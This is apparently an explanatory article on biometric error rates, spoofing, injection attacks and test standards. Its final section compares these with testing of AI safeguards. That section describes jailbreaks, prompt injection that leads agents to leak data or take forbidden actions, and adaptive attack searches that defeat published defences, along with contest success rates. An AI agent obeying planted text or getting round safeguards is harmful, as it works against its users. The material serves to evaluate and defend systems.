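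Phones use even stricter settings. If a phone stores 12 prints of a finger and the whole finger has a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 in 50,000, each comparison must have an FMR of about 1 in 600,000. That is 60 times stricter than the strictest setting in the table, so the table doesn't show how many current phones a DeepMasterPrint would unlock. *PrintListener* (2024) found that master prints succeeded less often at stricter settings, and that at a FAR of 0.1 per cent they succeeded much more often against partial prints than against complete ones.

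A maker can also choose the stored prints more carefully. Roy and colleagues scored each of a user's enrolled prints on how well it matched the user's other prints and how poorly it matched 30 MasterPrints, then kept a small set that did well on both. In their experiments, this reduced the success of MasterPrints that had not been used in the scoring, without making the system worse at recognising its owner.

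### Whether current face matchers have the same weakness

A master face is a generated face image meant to match many people in a face recognition system. In 2021, Shmelkin and colleagues reported that one such image could match more than 20 per cent of the people in a database at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent. They tested older matchers, including some they had used to create the faces. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues tested the published images on six newer matchers. At the same false match rate, the master faces matched at most 0.31 per cent of people, and their scores were similar to those of ordinary strangers.

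Terhörst and colleagues concluded that master faces succeed in areas where a particular matcher separates people badly. The generated faces were mostly very old or very young, which fits this explanation. The researchers expected the weakness to fade as matchers improved.

Paik and Hwang have since shown that it persists. Companies often buy face matching as a service and disclose which one they use, so an attacker can buy the same service and prepare faces for it without touching the target system. They did this with Amazon's face comparison service for about $100, and also tested openly available matchers. They then compared the prepared faces with randomly chosen strangers' faces, allowing both sets the same number of tries. The table gives the share of 10,572 enrolled people that each set matched on Amazon's service.

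| FMR | Tries | Strangers' faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.055% | 0.158% |
| 0.01% | 30 | 0.332% | 1.039% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 0.008% | 0.014% |
| 0.001% | 30 | 0.045% | 0.153% |

Current matchers still show the effect, but it is much smaller than 2021 headlines suggested. Master faces roughly tripled a stranger's chances of matching in most of these rows, and the largest increase for any matcher was 9.5 times. The highest multiples come from the strictest settings and are based on very few matched people. On one open matcher at an FMR of 0.001 per cent, five master faces matched about four of the 10,572 people (0.04 per cent).

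Terhörst and colleagues' finding that master faces don't transfer between matchers also needs qualifying. Paik and Hwang prepared a second set of faces using only an open matcher, without Amazon's service. With 30 tries at an FMR of 0.01 per cent, these faces matched 0.57 per cent of the same people, still more than the 0.33 per cent that strangers' faces matched.

A 1 per cent chance is of little use to an attacker who wants one particular account, but more useful to one who would accept any account, since 30 tries on each of 10,000 accounts would open about 104 of them instead of 33. An attacker is also more likely to get through a door that compares each visitor with every employee. With five tries at the first setting in the table and 100 employees, the chance of matching at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.00158)<sup>100</sup>, or about 15 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for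 a stranger. These figures assume that the image reaches the matcher. Paik and Hwang didn't attack any system in use, and a real attacker would still have to get the face past any liveness detector.

### Feeding images in behind the sensor

An injection attack bypasses the sensor. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 25456, gives the example of a virtual webcam. When a bank asks a new customer to show their face on video, the attacker's computer presents a software camera that plays a deepfake video of the victim's face.

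Presentation attack detection (PAD) tests don't cover injection attacks, which target data on its way from the sensor. The standards behind these tests, the ISO/IEC 30107 series, identify nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system but deal only with the first, the presentation of something to the sensor. Injection is an attack on the second. PAD can even push attackers towards injection. In 2024 Kévin Carta, the French laboratory director, explained that detectors good at recognising screens give attackers a reason to bypass the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

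The risk is greatest in remote identity checks, where the person being checked controls the camera, the phone and the software running on it. But it also applies to other traits and to devices that owners carry with them. *BrutePrint* (2023) examined ten popular phone models that together covered every common type of fingerprint sensor. The researchers found that the sensor data had too little protection, so they could substitute their own fingerprint images, which passed liveness detection and kept enough detail to match. They also found flaws that let them bypass the limit on attempts.

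The second flaw also undermines the FAR. At a FAR of 1 in 50,000 per attempt and with no limit on attempts, somebody with enough different fingerprint images would have an even chance of a false match after about 35,000 tries. A person could hardly press that many fingers on a sensor, but software can submit that many images.

### What the injection standards test

CEN, the European standards body, approved the first standard test, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), in October 2024 as a technical specification for an initial three years. ISO and IEC are basing their draft on it, and under the draft a laboratory has to vary both the injection method and the instrument. The injection method is how the attacker gets data into the system, such as a virtual camera or altered software. The instrument is the false sample, such as a deepfake made with a particular program.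 Each combination of a method and a kind of instrument counts as one attack type.

A system can look for signs of a virtual camera, which does not depend on the quality of the deepfake, or examine the video for signs of forgery, which does not depend on how the video reached the system. A product that relies on only one of these checks may fail completely once attackers find a way around it, so a buyer should ask which attack types the laboratory tried.

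The laboratory also presents genuine users, as in a PAD test. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of the European specification, excludes presentation attacks, attacks at other points in the system, and the cryptography that protects data inside a device. It also excludes false samples that the system refuses for poor quality, presumably so that a product gets no credit for rejecting a blurred deepfake. A customer therefore needs both a PAD test and an injection test, and neither would show whether the phone's secure chip works.

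The results of these tests will probably look less like an error rate than PAD results do. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the verdict depends partly on how much effort an attacker needs to find a way in and then to use it. This makes sense for software, where an attack that works once will often work every time until the maker fixes the flaw. A success rate of 2 per cent could mean that one attack type in 50 always works, and an attacker who discovers that type will use only that one.

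Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta began offering tests in June 2026, at up to three levels, and that the international standard is due in 2027. Some makers already advertise results. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* says that the company's product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of independent testing and turned away 1.3 per cent of genuine users. It also says that the US government's digital identity guidelines now refer to the European specification. Forty days of testing is substantial, and iProov deserves credit for publishing a false rejection rate as well. But the blocking result comes from a marketing sheet and covers the methods that the testers knew about at the time.

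Vendors' counts of injection attacks deserve less weight. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* repeats a forecast of more than 4 billion such attacks by 2028. Software can send the same false video thousands of times, so one criminal with a script may account for as many attacks as thousands of people wearing masks. A vendor can count only the attempts it detects, and it profits if customers find the number alarming. Even an accurate count would not include the share that succeed, which a bank needs to estimate its losses.

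### Deepfake detectors

A system that can't verify where a video came from has to detect whether the video is real. Makers of deepfake detectors usually support their products with a score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of real and generated clips. The score measures how well the detector handles clips of that quality from those generators. Deepfakes outside the benchmark may come from newer software, and criminals or messaging apps may have compressed, cropped or re-recorded them, which can erase the traces a detector relies on.

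Benchmark scores for deepfake detectors are therefore likely to overstate performance in use, just as tests on moulded fingers overstated how well fingerprint detectors handled ScreenSpoof fakes. How much any one detector's performance will drop is harder to predict. A useful benchmark for biometrics would also have to check that each fake resembles its target.

Buyers also have no common procedure for comparing detectors. ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, a planned standard for testing and reporting, is meant to make results comparable and repeatable, but it is still only an approved work item. Until it is published, two detectors that both advertise 98 per cent accuracy may have been tested on different fakes. A bank can learn more by running each candidate on the same set of recent attacks from its own records, together with videos of its customers taken on their own phones.

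## Turning separate error rates into an estimate of risk

An operator who knows a system's FAR from one test and its IAPAR from another still can't tell how often impostors will get in, because that also depends on how many of them use a fake and how many tries the system allows.

### Weighting strangers and fakes

Chingovska and colleagues, whose unprotected face matchers accepted about nine in ten fakes, combine the two rates in a weighted average:

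$$\text{false accepts}=(1-w)\times\mathrm{FAR}+w\times\mathrm{IAPAR}$$

Here *w* is the share of impostors who use a fake. Suppose the FAR is 0.01 per cent, the IAPAR is 7 per cent (the limit for the stronger FIDO levels) and one impostor in 100 uses a fake. The system then accepts about 0.08 per cent of impostors (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 7), eight times the FAR. About 88 per cent of the impostors it accepts used a fake.

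In this example, a better matcher would hardly help. Cutting the FAR from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 lowers the total only to 0.072 per cent, while halving the IAPAR lowers it to 0.045 per cent. With a FAR of 1 in 50,000 and an IAPAR of 7 per cent, fakes cause most false accepts once more than about one impostor in 3,500 uses one.

The accuracy of the formula's estimate depends on *w*, which developers can't know before a system is in use. Chingovska and colleagues expect few fakes at a supervised airport gate and more on unsupervised portable devices, so they calculate results for a range of values. In the example above, the total is 0.017 per cent if one impostor in 1,000 uses a fake and 0.71 per cent if one in ten does.

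The weight can also reflect losses. If an attacker with a fake steals ten times as much as a stranger who gets in by luck, the one person in 100 who uses a fake should get a weight of about 9 per cent, which raises the average to 0.65 per cent.

*Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* extends the formula to several kinds of attack, each with its own share π and its own acceptance rate:

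$$\text{false accepts}=\pi_0\,\mathrm{FAR}+\sum_a \pi_a\,\mathrm{IAPAR}_a$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 impostors, nine hold up photographs that work 2 per cent of the time and one wears a mask that works 20 per cent of the time. These ten contribute 0.038 percentage points to the success rate across all 1,000 impostors, and the mask contributes slightly more than the nine photographs combined.

Attackers can change how often each type of attack is used once they learn what works. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for spoof testing, gives the example of a system that detects every fake of nine types and none of a tenth. Its average detection rate is 90 per cent, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type evades detection every time.

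An operator may also want a rate for fakes that no laboratory has made yet. *Statistical Meta-Analysis* proposes simulating them, by treating a fake's matching score as a blend of a genuine user's score and a stranger's:

$$S_{\text{fake}}=\alpha\,S_{\text{genuine}}+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{stranger}}$$

The number α ranges from 0 to 1 and differs between fakes. Fakes made by the same method had similar values of α on different sensors and matchers, so the researchers could estimate how often a new system would accept a known kind of fake. They then varied α more widely to get a range of acceptance rates for unknown attacks, and the rates for some attacks not used to build the model fell within that range.

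The fitted values also depend heavily on the source of the copy. For photographs taken with the target's cooperation, α was above one half at least 90 per cent of the time, so the scores were mostly closer to the real person's than to a stranger's. For photographs taken without the target's cooperation, α was above one half only about 0.01 per cent of the time. The gap should be smaller today, because the matchers were old and current ones probably recognise people much better in casual pictures. An operator should still check which kind of picture an IAPAR was measured with before putting it into the formula.

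### Several tries

The weighted average describes one transaction, but a thief can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Tries | Stranger, FAR 1 in 50,000 | Stranger, FAR 1 in 10,000 | Fake, IAPAR 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 30% |
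| 10 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1% | 99.9% |

The right row depends on whether a rate is per transaction, like the FIDO Alliance's, or per attempt, like Android's spoof acceptance rate. A FIDO laboratory allows up to five attempts in a transaction, and a finished device may allow five transactions before it asks for a PIN. A thief could therefore make 25 attempts, but a FIDO rate already covers all the attempts in a transaction, so the right row is the one for five tries. Android's rate covers a single attempt, so the right row for a phone that allows 20 failures is the one for 20 tries.

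Tries in a real attack are not independent. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014), a report from a European research project, describes a "golden fake", made from a particular material, that opens a given scanner almost every time. A system might detect 99 per cent of fakes and still let that one through. An IAPAR of 7 per cent could mean that every fake works 7 per cent of the time, which gives the 30 per cent chance of success in five tries shown in the table. It could also mean that 7 per cent of fakes always work and the rest never do, in which case five tries with one fake still have only a 7 per cent chance of success.

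A careful attacker can do better than either figure. They can buy the same model of phone, test materials on it and use only the recipe that works, so even the first try on the victim's phone may succeed far more often than the laboratory's average. ISO/IEC similarly notes that a detector error rate above zero proves only that the fake can work, and that a more experienced tester may achieve a higher rate.

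Attempt limits are therefore most useful against weak attacks. Reducing the limit from 20 tries to five lowers an ordinary fake's chance of success from 77 to 30 per cent, if the tries are independent. It doesn't help against a golden fake that works on the first or second try. Tekampe and colleagues treat the number of tries as part of an attack's difficulty, rating an attack that needs one to three tries as easy and one that needs more than 50 as difficult. A limit of five would stop most difficult attacks, unless the attacker can get around it, as the BrutePrint researchers did on some phones.

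A limit on attempts also protects only one device or account. If a phone compares the fingerprint itself, an attacker has to get hold of each phone, but if a central server does the comparing, an attacker can make a few tries on each of many accounts without reaching the limit on any. For this reason, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's rules for logging in to government services, recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device.

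Suppose that thieves steal 10,000 phones a year from the customers of one maker. Each thief has five tries, the FAR is 1 in 50,000 and the IAPAR is 7 per cent. If 1 per cent of the thieves bring a fake, the other 9,900 open about one phone between them. The 100 with fakes open between seven and 30, depending on how independent their tries are. The numbers are invented, but they show how the maker could truthfully say that almost all thieves fail even though fakes cause most of the break-ins.

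### How much a clean result proves

These calculations treat the measured rates as exact. When a laboratory finds no successful attacks at all, the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the upper 95 per cent limit:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

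The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 150 failed attacks, the limit is about 2 per cent. After the 900 failed attacks in iBeta's Level 3 test of Incode's product, it is 0.33 per cent for all the fakes combined and about 1 per cent for each of the three species.

This holds only if the trials are independent, and in biometric tests they usually are not. The FIDO Alliance's example has 245 subjects and 298,900 comparisons between different people. If all the comparisons were independent and none produced a match, the FAR would be below 1 in 100,000. But 245 people form only 29,890 pairs, and each pair is compared ten times. Counting each pair once raises the limit to about 1 in 10,000. Even that is optimistic, because each person belongs to 244 pairs and two fingers of one volunteer may count as two subjects.

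The Alliance also uses 80 per cent confidence, which changes the 3 in the formula to 1.6. For 25 subjects, who form 300 pairs, this gives its limit of 0.54 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, finding no false accepts in those 300 pairs would show only that the FAR is below 1 per cent.

Tests with fakes have even fewer independent trials. ISO/IEC notes that the uncertainty depends on how many artefacts and individuals the laboratory uses. With 15 people and ten tries each, a FIDO laboratory makes 150 tries per species of fake. If a fake that fails once always fails, the laboratory has in effect run only 15 trials. If no fake is accepted, the upper limit on the acceptance rate is then 18 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

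The Alliance is also stricter about uncertainty in the FAR than in the IAPAR. The upper end of the FAR's confidence interval has to be below the limit, whereas for the IAPAR only the measured rate does. A species that succeeds in ten of 150 tries is within the 7 per cent limit, yet its true rate could be about 12 per cent even if all the tries were independent. However, the Alliance expects makers to design products well within the limits so that they don't fail through bad luck.

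### Android's margin of error

The numbers in Android's table of attempts and margins of error follow almost exactly from the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

*p* is the success rate and *e* is the margin of error. The table's numbers fit a *p* of one half, which gives the largest *n*. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts.

Testing a phone near the 7 per cent limit takes far fewer attempts. At *p* = 0.07, the 100 attempts in the guide's minimum test give a margin of five points if they are independent. With the 385 attempts that the table lists for a five-point margin, the range narrows to between 4.5 and 9.5 per cent.

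A tester who makes the number of attempts per person given in the table will make 3,850 attempts on ten people. The formula would put the margin for all of them together below one point, which is far too small if people differ. Suppose the fake of one person works 70 per cent of the time and the other nine fakes never work. The average is 7 per cent, but its margin, calculated from the differences between the ten people, is about 14 points. Thousands more attempts with the same ten fakes would not reduce that margin.

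Such statistics also cover only the species tested. ISO/IEC observes that age, thickness, moisture and mixing ratio all affect a fake finger, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of species from current materials. Testing a proper sample would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't apply to new materials.

### One figure for the whole system

Buyers often want a single number. One candidate is the RIAPAR, which the ISO/IEC standard added in its 2023 edition. Busch (2024), who leads the working group behind the standard, defines it in *Presentation Attack Detection* as the IAPAR plus the FRR at the same threshold. A system that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 100 per cent, so neither gets a good score. But the RIAPAR leaves out the FAR, so a system can improve its score while letting in more strangers.

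The table applies this rate and the weighted average to Chingovska and colleagues' four matchers without liveness detection, using their published error rates.

| Matcher | RIAPAR | False accepts if 1% of impostors use a fake |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 91.7% | 0.96% |
| LGBPHS | 90.6% | 2.3% |
| GJet | 95.2% | 1.2% |
| ISV | 92.8% | 0.93% |

LGBPHS has the best RIAPAR, but it accepts far more strangers than the other three, which gives it the worst weighted average. None of the four would be acceptable where fakes are common. The RIAPAR shows this clearly, but the weighted average makes them look acceptable because it assumes that 99 per cent of impostors are strangers.

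Chingovska and colleagues go further and use the expected share of fakes to choose the threshold. Their second weight, β, sets the importance of false accepts against false rejects:

$$\text{weighted error}=\beta\times\text{false accepts}+(1-\beta)\times\mathrm{FRR}$$

The researchers pick values for *w* and β, find the threshold that balances the two terms on one set of recordings, and then measure the weighted error on another set. Repeating this for every *w* from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each system. With β at one half, ISV was the best of the unprotected matchers when fakes were very rare, but GJet overtook it as fakes became more common. With liveness detectors added, ISV was best at every *w*.

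The curve can also be reduced to its average height, which was 0.117 for GJet and 0.158 for ISV without liveness detection. This average gives equal weight to the case where 90 per cent of impostors use fakes and the case where 1 per cent do, so GJet's advantage may not hold for a particular buyer. The method also allows averaging over a narrower range of proportions, which avoids the problem.

Busch advises against rating a detector by its equal error rate or the mean of its two error rates. He recommends giving the BPCER at a fixed APCER, such as 5 per cent. A buyer comparing whole systems could do the equivalent by fixing the highest tolerable FRR and comparing each system's FAR and its IAPAR for the worst species at that FRR.

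### What the US guidelines require

Temoshok and colleagues' guidelines, finalized in July 2025, treat the error rates very differently. The guidelines use "shall" for binding requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Subject | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups | Required |
| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Recommended |
| PAD for faces | Must be present | Required |
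| PAD for fingerprints and irises | Should be present | Recommended |
| IAPAR | Below 7% | Recommended |
| Voice comparison | Not allowed | Required |

The earlier limit on the false match rate was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The new limit applies to zero-effort impostors. Because the same threshold has to serve everyone, the group with the highest false match rate determines how strict it must be. Agencies have to consider differences by sex and skin tone where these affect the results. A test limited to those two could miss differences by country of birth, such as the high false match rate that Grother found between men born in Vietnam.

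Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation. They also note that biometric traits are not secrets, because anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from an object. Their main protection is to allow biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. A fingerprint system with no spoof detection can therefore comply with their requirements, as long as the attacker would also need the device.

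After five failures in a row, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable the biometric. A system with PAD that meets the requirements may allow ten failures before the delay and 100 in total. The extra attempts are convenient for honest users, but they offset some of the protection that PAD adds. If a fake has an IAPAR of 7 per cent and attempts are independent, it would succeed 52 per cent of the time within ten attempts and almost always within 100. The delays would add only about 45 minutes. Agencies may set lower limits, and these results are a good reason to do so.

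### When the false accept rate is enough

People who defend the FAR as a security figure can argue that most phone thieves want the handset and don't target its owner. A thief who tries a finger on the sensor before selling the phone is very nearly the zero-effort impostor of the test. The argument also holds well for someone who finds a lost phone, and it means that the FAR predicts the outcome of most attempted intrusions. With the rates in Android's strongest class, though, zero-effort attempts make up most of the successful intrusions only if fewer than about one intruder in 3,500 has a good fake.

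Even a thief with no particular victim in mind may be able to make a fake fingerprint, because the owner's prints are often on the stolen phone. The ScreenSpoof fakes in the 2025 LivDet competition were made from such prints. But making a fake takes time and skill, and most thieves won't go to that trouble for an unknown person's phone. When the intruder is a relative, or a stranger of the same age, sex and race, the average FAR understates the chance of a false match even without a fake.

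The cost per victim is another reason to think that fakes are rare. A stolen list of passwords can open thousands of accounts, while a fake finger or mask opens one person's. Busch puts the price of a custom silicone mask at more than $3,000. If such a mask has a 30 per cent chance of working within five tries, a successful attack must bring in more than $10,000 for the attacker to break even on average. Ordinary customers are therefore much safer than one would expect from an IAPAR of 7 per cent.

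The protection is much weaker against cheap fakes. At Schneier's figure of about $10 for the ingredients of a gelatin finger, the same calculation gives $33, plus the attacker's time. Tekampe and colleagues separate the effort of discovering an attack from the effort of using it. Somebody may need months of research to find a recipe, but once it is public, others can follow it quickly and with less skill. Tekampe and colleagues also rate a system by its easiest successful attack, because attackers will choose that one. For injected deepfakes, an attacker may need to do little more for each victim than find a photograph and run a program, so the argument from cost hardly applies.

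The strongest defence is that a biometric is often a second factor. An attacker on another continent who has a perfect copy of someone's fingerprint cannot use it if the bank also requires the owner's phone, so neither the FAR nor the IAPAR matters much for that attacker. But if a thief already has the phone, the biometric may be the only barrier left. NIST's rules require a separate biometric check to use an authenticator on a phone that is already unlocked, but both checks may use the same finger, so a fake that unlocked the phone will probably pass the second check too.

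Some systems have no second factor that is hard for an attacker to get. When a bank checks identity remotely, the applicant supplies the licence, the selfie and the device, so the bank should rely much more on results for similar-looking impostors, fakes and injected video than on the FAR.

Even against strangers, a biometric at NIST's limit, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, is weaker than a six-digit one-time code. An attacker who makes a hundred guesses at the code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, compared with about 1 in 100 for a hundred independent tries at the biometric. People accept that difference because a fingerprint is quicker to use.

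The FAR has one advantage over the IAPAR, in that other laboratories can reproduce it. ISO/IEC expects biometric error rates to change little when a tester adds more people or recruits a different representative group. It does not expect the same of spoof tests, whose results depend on the materials and the tester's skill. A buyer can therefore use the FAR, at a stated FRR, to choose between two matchers, and treat an IAPAR as evidence about the particular attacks that one laboratory tried.

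## Testing AI detectors and safeguards against people trying to defeat them

Websites that have to keep children out increasingly ask visitors for a selfie and use software to estimate their age. The software doesn't identify anyone, so a child only has to look old enough, not match a stored record. The published accuracy figures have the same limitation as a false accept rate (FAR) because they come from people who weren't trying to look older.

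### Children who try to look older

The main source of such figures is NIST, which tests age estimation software on photographs from the files of the US border and immigration agencies and the FBI. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that in October 2024 the best algorithm, Idemia's, was off by about 2.75 years on average on both application and border-crossing photographs. With errors of that size, an age check set at exactly 18 would let in many 16- and 17-year-olds. Operators can add a margin by adopting "Challenge 25", a rule used by shops that sell alcohol, and asking anyone who looks younger than 25 for proof of age. In the May 2026 results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest false positive rate under this rule was 1.7 per cent, give or take one percentage point.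 A wider margin lets in fewer minors but turns away more young adults, a trade-off like the one in setting a matcher's threshold.

The minors in that 1.7 per cent correspond to zero-effort impostors, since they showed their own unaltered faces and got through on a software error. Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, estimated how often disguises would work for minors. To avoid coaching real children, they used an AI image editor to add beards, grey hair, make-up and wrinkles to 329 pictures of people aged 10 to 21, then ran the pictures through eight age estimators. Of the faces that an estimator had first classified as a minor's, between 28 and 69 per cent were classified as an adult's after adding only a beard, depending on the estimator. With all four changes, the range was 59 to 83 per cent.

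A teenager with an eyebrow pencil would probably fool the estimators less often, because a beard added with an image editor looks more convincing. The pictures also included people aged 18 to 21, and an estimator that first mistakes a 20-year-old for a minor and then changes its answer has correctly let in an adult. But a real teenager can look at the result, redraw the moustache and try again. Biometric Update describes a second study, by three Greek academics, in which stubble, moustaches, eye make-up and lipstick also fooled some of seven estimators.

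Setting the threshold above the legal age gives some protection. The full disguise added 7.7 years to the estimated age on average, so a child whom the software would normally estimate to be 16 would appear to be nearly 24. That child would pass a check set at 18 but would still have to show proof of age under Challenge 25.

It is less clear how often children succeed in practice. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey of 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, in which 32 per cent of the children admitted to getting round an age check within two months. This is not a failure rate for face checks, because it includes other methods. The most common were typing in a false birthday (13 per cent) and using somebody else's login (9 per cent) or device (8 per cent). One mother caught her son drawing on a moustache, after which the software verified him as 15. To estimate how often such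 tricks work, a researcher would also have to count the failed attempts.

### Carrying the biometric terms over

The makers of AI chatbots face a similar problem with people who want dangerous help. They train the model to refuse, and many add classifiers, separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block the suspicious ones. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its maker forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. Injection is most dangerous when the model runs an agent, an AI system that can use tools to send messages, change files or spend money.

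| Biometric testing | Testing of AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Zero-effort impostor | Plainly worded harmful request |
| Attack species | Attack family, such as role-play or disguised text |
| Calibration, the search for the angle at which a fake works best | Adaptive attack |
| IAPAR | Attack success rate |
| BPCER | Share of harmless requests blocked |
| Attempt limit | Limits on an account, such as suspension |

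Like the FAR, a safeguard's failure rate on plainly worded requests is a poor guide to how it will perform against a determined attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes election-related tests of both single requests and sustained pressure. When testers sent Mythos 5.1 single harmful requests, 99.67 per cent of its responses were harmless. When they kept pressing over a whole conversation, it responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time. The failure rate was about 1 in 300 in the first test and about 1 in 10 in the second, but the tests score answers differently, so the comparison is rough.

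As with a liveness detector, the attack success rate is incomplete without the success rate for honest users. In a test of coding requests reported in the same card, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of malicious requests and helped with 98.4 per cent of legitimate ones, many of which sounded alarming.

Account limits work differently for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A developer can suspend a user who sends fifty jailbreak attempts. In a prompt injection, the requests come from the victim's own account, and the attacker may not have an account.

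### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

A static test uses a fixed set of inputs chosen without regard to the system under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the input in response to how the system behaves. Researchers learned how much such adjustment matters from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Altering a few pixels can make an image classifier misread a picture that looks normal to a person. The attacker usually finds which pixels to change with the classifier's gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the output.

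Many defences against adversarial examples looked strong in their designers' tests, but other researchers later broke them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, which stalled the standard attack but left the classifier about as fragile as before. Using attacks adapted to each design, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, even though the designers had tried to test them with adapted attacks. Designers may stop attacking their own defences too early because they hope the attacks will fail.

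Research on language models went back to static tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that designers often test defences with published lists of attack texts that worked against older models, which is like testing every new fingerprint reader with the gelatin fingers of 2002. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

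There were four types of defence. Some add instructions that remind the model what the user asked for, some retrain the model on examples of attacks, and some put a detector in front of the model. The rest rely on a secret, such as a hidden test phrase that the model will fail to repeat if it is following injected text.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly wrote a batch of texts, tried them on the defended system and based the next batch on those that came closest to working. In the version the researchers used most against agents, one AI model wrote the texts and another scored the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 tries per scenario.

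The table gives results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text from AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks. The last column is the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed with the defence on.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
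| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, yet the adaptive attack got past them in most scenarios.

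An attack success rate of zero in a static test may not be due to the defence. The fixed attack also failed every time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. A company could add a useless filter to that model, run the static test and truthfully report that no attack got through.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, about half as many as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its remaining resistance if somebody tuned it to block fewer harmless texts. They did not test this, but their doubt is reasonable given how steeply the APCER of face detectors depends on the BPCER.

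The attacks had advantages that a criminal may lack. The search tested its texts on the same system and task that the researchers then used to score it, and it could see the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on effort, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work it took. Successful searches against the systems in the table still took few tries, with a median between 13 and 46 depending on the defence. Keeping the design secret gave MELON limited protection. On another base model, the attack succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios without knowledge of how MELON works and in 95 per cent with it.

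### What hundreds of human attackers add

People still find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The best contestant succeeded in 75 per cent.

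The contest also shows that the success rate per submission can be misleading. With one of Google's models, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8 per cent with PromptGuard running. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted a text that worked. For some combinations of model and defence the rate rounded to 0.0 per cent, although the researchers report that contestants beat every challenge. An attacker needs only one success, which such a rate can hide among thousands of failures.

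A larger contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tested 22 leading models as agents in 44 simulated settings where companies might use them, such as a medical assistant with access to patients' records. For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make the agents break their rules. About 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 per cent. Every model broke every type of rule at least once.

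Counted by session instead of by attempt, the average success rate was 12.7 per cent. It depended heavily on the route of the attack.

| What the attacker wanted | Asking the agent directly | Planting text for it to read |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Forbidden actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

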